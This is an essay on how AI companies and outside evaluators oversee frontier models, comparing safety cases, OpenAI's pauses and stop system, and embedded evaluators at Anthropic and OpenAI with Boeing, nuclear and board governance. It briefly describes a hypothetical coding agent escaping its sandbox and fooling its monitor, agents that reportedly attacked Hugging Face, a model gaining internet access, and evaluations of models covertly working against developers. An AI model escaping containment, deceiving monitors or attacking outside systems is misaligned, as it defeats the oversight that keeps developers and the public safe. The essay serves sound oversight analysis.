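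### An argument that someone can check

A safety case gives auditors and veto holders something definite to examine. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas operators in regulations of 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to show why its own installation is safe, not just follow a list of rules, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to go ahead.

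Suppose an AI company wants its staff to start using a new coding agent. A very short safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next three months, the agent will not break into outside computers while staff use it. |
| Argument | It works in a sealed environment. If it tries to get out, a monitor will alert someone who can stop it. |
| Evidence | The agent failed to escape in 200 deliberate attempts. The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged escapes. |
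| Doubt | The agent may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. An agent able to escape may also be able to fool the monitor. |

The answer depends heavily on the last row. After 200 failed escape attempts, the company can be 95% confident only that the agent would escape in fewer than about 1.5% of attempts. If the monitor misses 5% of escapes and its failures are independent of the sealed environment's, the agent would escape unnoticed in at most about one attempt in 1,300. If the agent fools the monitor whenever it escapes, the limit is one in 67, or twenty times higher, and a reviewer who reads only the evidence would miss this difference.

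Safety cases can also turn into paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

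Feakins and colleagues worry that AI companies could make the same mistake. They argue that the companies and researchers writing AI safety cases have taken the name from older industries but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. Many AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover every stage from the choice of training data, through training and release, until the developer retires the model.

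This is good advice, but AI companies can follow it only in part. Developers do not directly choose most of what a model learns the way engineers choose the shape of a turbine blade, so a record of careful training decisions is weaker evidence about the result. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the older industries' quantitative methods to struggle with AI, and note that the AI industry lacks the established standards that engineers elsewhere use to derive safety requirements. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risk is what a safety case is for. But the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case presumably knew that too, so understanding the purpose of a safety case is not enough to produce a good one.

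### OpenAI's brakes

OpenAI twice stopped important work in 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for greater caution: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and began rewriting its safety rules.

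The second pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The two pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept a delay, but they don't show whether anyone could have imposed one against the leaders' wishes.

OpenAI has also made stopping faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system breaks down.

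The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. If a monitor takes five minutes to raise an alarm and the person on duty takes ten to decide, the model keeps running for more than 15 minutes. At Thiokol the decision took all evening, and a faster way to cancel the launch would have changed nothing. An AI company can speed up the decision by letting junior staff halt a job on suspicion alone. If a false alarm costs $10,000 in lost time and an escape would cost $10 million, a halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above one in a thousand. Staff on duty should not have to prove more than that, or fear losing their jobs over a false alarm.

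Refusing to release a finished model costs much more, so companies treat it as a separate decision. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. That closes an important gap: OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's risk process only to released models and some internal uses, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing.

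OpenAI has started to move safety cases earlier too. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This partly meets Feakins and colleagues' call for safety cases to cover training. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

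### Who can overrule whom

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decision. The group has no veto, so it is much weaker than the Columbia board's technical authority. The executives who answer for revenue and release dates can reject its advice.

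Anthropic's 2025 policy left launch decisions to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share them with the board. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that had reached a dangerous level of ability could be generally released only after an internal governance body found its safety case adequate. Google DeepMind later extended this kind of review to some large-scale internal uses, which OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covered only in part. At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to release it.

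OpenAI and Anthropic differed more in what they did in August 2026 than in their rules. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Such a report gives outsiders more to examine than an assurance alone would, but it is still Anthropic's judgment of its own safeguards. OpenAI's pause does not show that Anthropic needed to pause too.

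### Ways around a veto

A company can give someone a veto and still make sure they seldom use it. Executives can appoint someone agreeable, cut that person's budget, or replace a person who refuses too often. The Navy limits this risk by giving the director of its reactor programme a term of at least eight years. In an AI company, a safety chief with a fixed term and a protected budget would be harder to replace or weaken, though someone who works with the same colleagues for eight years may come to overlook the same risks they do.

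Managers can also avoid a veto by keeping a decision away from the person who holds it. Managers at Marshall kept the O-ring dispute at their own level, so it never reached anyone who could have stopped the launch. An AI company could do this by calling a release a "research preview", or by letting thousands of employees use a model that it officially describes as still in testing. To prevent this, a company can decide when a review is required based on what the model can do and what it can access, whatever the project is called. It can also let the safety staff decide which cases need review, as the Columbia board wanted.

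An additional check can make people less careful, because each may rely on the others. In 1986 Hardy said he would defer to Thiokol if it objected, and Thiokol's managers reconsidered partly because Marshall's experts seemed confident. The Columbia board also warned against blind faith in extra layers of protection, because they add complexity and can interact in ways nobody intended.

These objections are reasons to design a veto carefully. They apply even more strongly to advice, which executives can ignore without having to capture or avoid anyone. The hardest case is a chief executive who overrules every objection to a launch, openly and in writing, because a rival is about to release its own model. The written record will restrain that chief executive only if someone outside management reads it and can act on it.

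## Can outside inspectors working inside a company stay independent?

An outsider who works inside a company can spot problems early and talk to the people who know most about them, but also comes to depend on the company for information, goodwill and sometimes money. American aviation went further and let a manufacturer's employees act for the regulator. At Boeing, this arrangement helped an unsafe aircraft enter service, and 346 people died.

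### How Boeing approved its own aircraft

An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so for decades it has used delegated certification, in which a company's own employees give official safety approvals. In the older version, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who stayed on the company's payroll but answered to the agency for their approvals. In 2009 it authorised Boeing to appoint and manage these employees itself. Boeing's unit grew to about 1,500 employees, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen.

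In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet that burned much less fuel because of new engines. The following summer American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but decided instead to put new engines on the 737 and call it the 737 MAX. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training.

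The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them farther forward, so the nose tended to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software, called MCAS, to push it back down. In the original design, MCAS acted only if two measurements agreed. One was the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, measured by a sensor, and the other was the force of the manoeuvre. It could move the horizontal part of the tail by only 0.6 degrees.

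In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the forces are weaker, so it dropped the force measurement and let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so a single broken sensor could now cause the software to push the nose down repeatedly.

Some people at Boeing had seen the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015, one of the delegated engineers asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

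The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the 2016 change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training said they had not. The training staff agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA also handed most of the checking to Boeing, increasing the number of certification plans it delegated from 28 of 87 early in the project to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

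On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Within weeks, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

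### What Congress found and changed

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed commercial pressure, bad assumptions about how pilots would react, and Boeing's concealment of important information. It also found several cases in which delegated staff had failed to pass safety information to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the delegated staff who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

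The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. Moving every approval back into the agency would not have solved that problem.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects as a delegate, and delegates have a right to talk to the agency directly. A company can face penalties if its managers interfere with delegates. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about changes to critical systems, and the agency must examine new critical features itself before delegating their approval.

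By the time a legally required expert panel reported in February 2024, Boeing had reorganised the unit to give managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the delegates. Delegates had better protection than in 2016, but Boeing still employed them, and the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the order in which the company chose people for layoffs.

The United States has kept delegation, but under tighter control. The FAA took over the final inspection and approval of each new MAX in 2019. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority to certify on its behalf for three years instead of the usual five. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final approvals, in alternate weeks with the FAA.

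### Inspectors who work at the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s. It normally posts at least two full-time resident inspectors to a site. The plant has to provide an office, but the inspectors are government employees. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the plant's staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

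The commission moves a resident inspector after seven years at most, so that inspectors do not become loyal to people they have come to know well. Inspectors cannot own shares in the companies they inspect. They cannot shut down a reactor themselves. They report a problem to the commission's regional office, which can escalate it, and the commission can order an immediate shutdown. The commission also publishes their inspection reports.

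The nuclear industry pays for most of this through fees, so an operator helps to fund its own inspectors, just as Boeing pays its delegates. But federal rules set the fees, and the operator cannot pick a more agreeable inspector or withhold the money after a bad report.

Resident inspectors still sometimes fail to act on warning signs. At Davis-Besse, where corrosion ate into the reactor vessel, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force found that the commission's own inspectors had known about corrosive deposits, clogged filters and other signs of trouble but had not followed them up. An inspector's independence also does little good if the agency backs down, as senior officials did over that plant's shutdown order and as Japan's captured regulator did before Fukushima.

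### METR at Anthropic

AI companies used to invite outsiders mainly to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a tester working outside the company cannot see. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff.

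The first such assessment took place in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks examining how Anthropic monitored the AI agents it used internally and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators continuously. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the team's six members with equipment and workspace.

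春夏冬 (2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms, in the Japanese-language *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The six people from METR can use roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about the internal structure of its models, though it says it will share the structural information if a risk assessment needs it. It encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The rest of METR must stay separate from the six so that Anthropic's secrets do not spread.

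METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic cannot veto it. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and makes the final decision on what falls into them. METR may tell readers how much access it had and whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less information and weaker rights. Those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels see only what the company chooses to show them and need its approval to publish.

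METR's first reports after the announcement came out on terms more favourable to Anthropic than those of the new arrangement. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, because they had started work before the new arrangement. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July had been low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. They also doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk.

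On 5 November METR published two more documents, and this time Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

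### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The company's descriptions, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the assessors' own announcements show that the four had different tasks.

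| Assessor | Purpose | Scale and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | To find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | To study the inner workings of models and help OpenAI monitor and correct their training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
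| METR | To look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own checks may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | To judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models |

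Goodfire least resembles an inspector. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. According to that report, Goodfire turned the offer down, which is some evidence of its independence. But its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a consultant than to an outside check.

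Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can explain its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

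Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter restrictions. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can tell the public if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. But the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute to that committee directly.

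Employees' statements are harder to use. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team has been ignoring alarms at weekends, Apollo can check any records of those alarms and report them. Without records, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

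There is a case for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it gives the company control over what inspectors can learn from employees, who can provide evidence when records are missing. The House committee learned a great deal about pressure at Boeing from what employees had written and said to one another.

### Was Altman's promise kept?

Many safety researchers do not think outside inspectors can stay independent while working inside a company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors had a very narrow scope and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for messaging. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo,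 its staff must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

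Transluce's own description largely settles the argument, because it says its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee even though it had good reason to describe the arrangement favorably. By late November, OpenAI had not done what Altman said it would, but it still may, since both sides plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Even with more access, assessors may find some staff reluctant to talk because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

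### Why companies redact

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It withholds information about the structure of its models from evaluators because they also work with its rivals, a leak would be damaging, and the information seldom matters to a risk assessment. It described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

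Charnock and colleagues add a legal reason, which is that what an evaluator writes may later become evidence in a lawsuit. This happened when a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies also want time to fix a weakness before outsiders learn about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles OpenAI published in September.

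These are good reasons to remove material. A report that explained how to defeat a company's safeguards would be dangerous, and one that taught rivals how to train models faster could speed up the race it was meant to make safer. But METR was trying to find out how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and nearly any detailed answer would interest a competitor, so the second reason applies most strongly to the best evidence.

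Readers then have to trust METR's judgment, which is less reassuring when the evidence is hard to interpret. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might escape human control. An accountant can certify that a company followed accepted rules without showing the public every invoice, but an AI evaluator has few accepted rules to apply, so other experts need to see more of the evidence to judge the conclusion.

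Trade secrets are less of a problem for nuclear operators. A competitor would gain little from a resident inspector's report on a leaking pump, and Ellis counted the lack of trade secrets among the conditions that made peer evaluation possible. For AI companies, Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any removal was material to the conclusions. As written, Anthropic's October terms come close to this.

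### The terms evaluators want

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluation organisations, which Transluce's *Governance* page says Transluce founded and chairs. More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) when it came out on 18 September. It asks for five things:

- The companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
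- Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their findings, methods and terms, subject to limited redactions, and to talk to the company's board without a filter.
- They should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
- They should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

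OpenAI's programme partly meets the second condition, because its four organisations look at different things. Its pre-approved list of employees falls short of the fifth, and its ban on publishing results about internal models is hard to reconcile with the third. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer on access, but only METR has that level of access, so the evaluators at that level are less varied.

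Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts with the company's own safety claims. A company states, for instance, that its training did not reward a model for deceiving its developers, and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute this and publishes the result. This gives the assessment a definite question, much as a safety case does. It also leaves the company some control over what is assessed, because an evaluator who checks only stated claims may never look at a danger the company has not mentioned. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

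Before any company had hosted an embedded evaluator, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to tell the public how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best practice of January 2026, and its auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word, and assess the company as a whole as well as its models. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

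By these descriptions, METR's October arrangement at Anthropic looks like a serious attempt at level 2. OpenAI's pilots are harder to classify because they cover a few areas in depth, but only what OpenAI agreed to show. Neither arrangement could rule out a determined effort to deceive the inspectors.

### Who chooses the inspector?

Boeing's delegates, resident inspectors and embedded evaluators all work inside the company they check. They differ in almost everything else.

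| | Boeing's delegates before the 2020 law | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Boeing | The regulator, mostly from fees on the industry | Anthropic has discussed letting METR use its own funds | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs |
| Who chooses them | Boeing | The regulator | Anthropic, by contract with METR | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff |
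| What they can see | The designs and tests they have to approve | The whole plant, without notice | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with a few exclusions | Selected models, records and staff |
| Who can publish | Neither the delegates nor the public had a right to publication | The regulator | METR, subject to redactions | The assessors, subject to redactions |
| Who can stop the work | Delegates could refuse an approval, and the FAA could refuse a certificate | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |

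Unlike Boeing's delegates, embedded evaluators can publish and do not rely on the company for a salary. But a delegate could hold up an aircraft by refusing to approve it. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company, and sometimes its board and the public, but depends on others to act. Charnock and colleagues want serious problems to go to the board, and eventually to a government body if nobody resolves them.

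A company that chooses its evaluators can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest and resists pressure. Suppose five evaluators examine the same model and estimate the chance of a serious accident at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 9%. If the company invites back only the one who said 2%, the public will hear only that evaluator's estimate from then on. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and companies in either direction. US law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised.

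Some critics think the evaluators are already too close to the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a revolving door between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety.

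In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard for independent evaluations. He says that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

Better disclosure rules could close the first of these gaps. The second is harder to close, and METR admitted to a similar worry in its Hugging Face report. Still, METR has reported that Anthropic's safeguards were not the main reason its models were safe, and that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold without saying so. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out both findings. Outsiders cannot judge whether METR would be as frank about a finding that could set Anthropic back by months.

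Gyges' point about revocable authority has no such answer. As long as hosting evaluators is voluntary, a company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Charnock and colleagues note that a voluntary arrangement may also penalize the wrong companies, since those that let evaluators in risk embarrassment and lawsuits that the others avoid. Governments have begun to act on this. The EU's AI Office has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its AI safety law, though each developer still chooses its own auditor.

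## Can a board or trust put safety ahead of investors?

Inside the company, a chief executive who overrules a safety objection or ends an inspector's access normally answers only to the board of directors. In most companies, shareholders elect the board. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to give much of that power to people whose first duty is to the public. Whether these people can resist investors depends on whether they can see what the company is doing and make decisions about it, whether anyone can override or replace them, and whether they have ever refused something when refusing was costly.

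### What directors owe shareholders

Delaware law governs most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires directors to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Shareholders can vote directors out, sue them, or sell the company to a buyer who will replace them.

Courts seldom second-guess an ordinary business decision made honestly and with reasonable care, so a board could delay a model for six months on the grounds that a disaster would ruin the company. The delay would be harder to defend in court if the board openly put the public ahead of shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Its founders wanted to protect the site's community-minded culture from eBay, a shareholder. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company cannot adopt a policy that openly rejects maximising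 its value for shareholders.

Directors' duty to shareholders is strictest when a company is for sale. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

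### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, says the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

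This would have given Twitter's directors a lawful reason to refuse. In the two-firm race, it would let a board count the 10,000 that an accident costs society as well as the 100 it costs the firm. But the law only permits directors to count the larger figure and does not specify how much weight they must give it. A decision satisfies the law if the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve, so a board that spent one afternoon considering the danger and then launched would probably comply.

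Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would cost $20 billion, but many pension funds could meet the $2 million threshold. The victims of an accident could sue for their injuries, but not because the board had neglected the company's public purpose. Shareholders can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary one, and since 2020 Delaware has by default required only a simple majority. Musk's AI company, xAI, which was incorporated in Nevada, had dropped its benefit status by May 2024.

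There is little experience with large, publicly listed benefit corporations. An Associated Press story published by ABC News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems among the few that are listed, all much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

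### Four days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and needed far more money than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

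On paper, OpenAI's board was about as strong as a board can be. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Four days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

Nobody had found a flaw in the OpenAI board's legal power, but most of what the board controlled depended on employees who could leave. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to do so, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Staff had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt. A hypothetical employee with $1 million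 in shares might see an even chance of their value falling to $200,000 if Altman stayed away. That employee would have an expected loss of $400,000 from the dismissal, and would risk little by signing the letter once Microsoft had promised everyone a job.

The directors also gave the staff little reason to side with them. They published no examples of what Altman had done, and loyalty to him or confusion may have influenced the staff as much as money did. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. A board cannot easily make its case in public when it has not been given the facts it needs.

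Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. An outside review attributed it to a breakdown in trust between him and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So the directors lost a dispute over who ran the company, which is a worse sign for future boards hoping to stop a dangerous model than losing a dispute over safety would have been.

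Politicians, as well as investors and staff, can get a dismissal reversed. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Peck, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, reinstated Huang as chief executive in November 2026 after President Trump urged its board to do so.

### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI then proposed a structure more familiar to investors, which would have ended the charity's control. Because OpenAI held charitable assets, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI said the charity would stay in control. The revised restructuring took effect that October.

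The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. It also received the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Investors' returns are no longer capped. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

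The attorneys general allowed this on conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary benefit-corporation law would let them balance the two. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation. It can demand safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own rules would permit it. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. OpenAI must also warn the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance, so they can object if the arrangement weakens. Nobody outside an ordinary benefit corporation can do this.

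The weak point is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company board they oversee. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter was also on the company's board, Altman included. The conditions required only that a second foundation director be off the company's board within a year. A director who has approved a launch budget as a member of the company's board is unlikely to object to the launch as a member of the foundation's.

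The foundation also has a lot of money at stake. If a long delay cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $6.5 billion it could have spent on medical research or other good works. Its directors would not receive that money themselves, but they might sincerely believe that the public would be better off with the launch.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust separates overseers more completely from any financial interest in the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They own no Anthropic shares, serve one-year terms, and choose their own successors.

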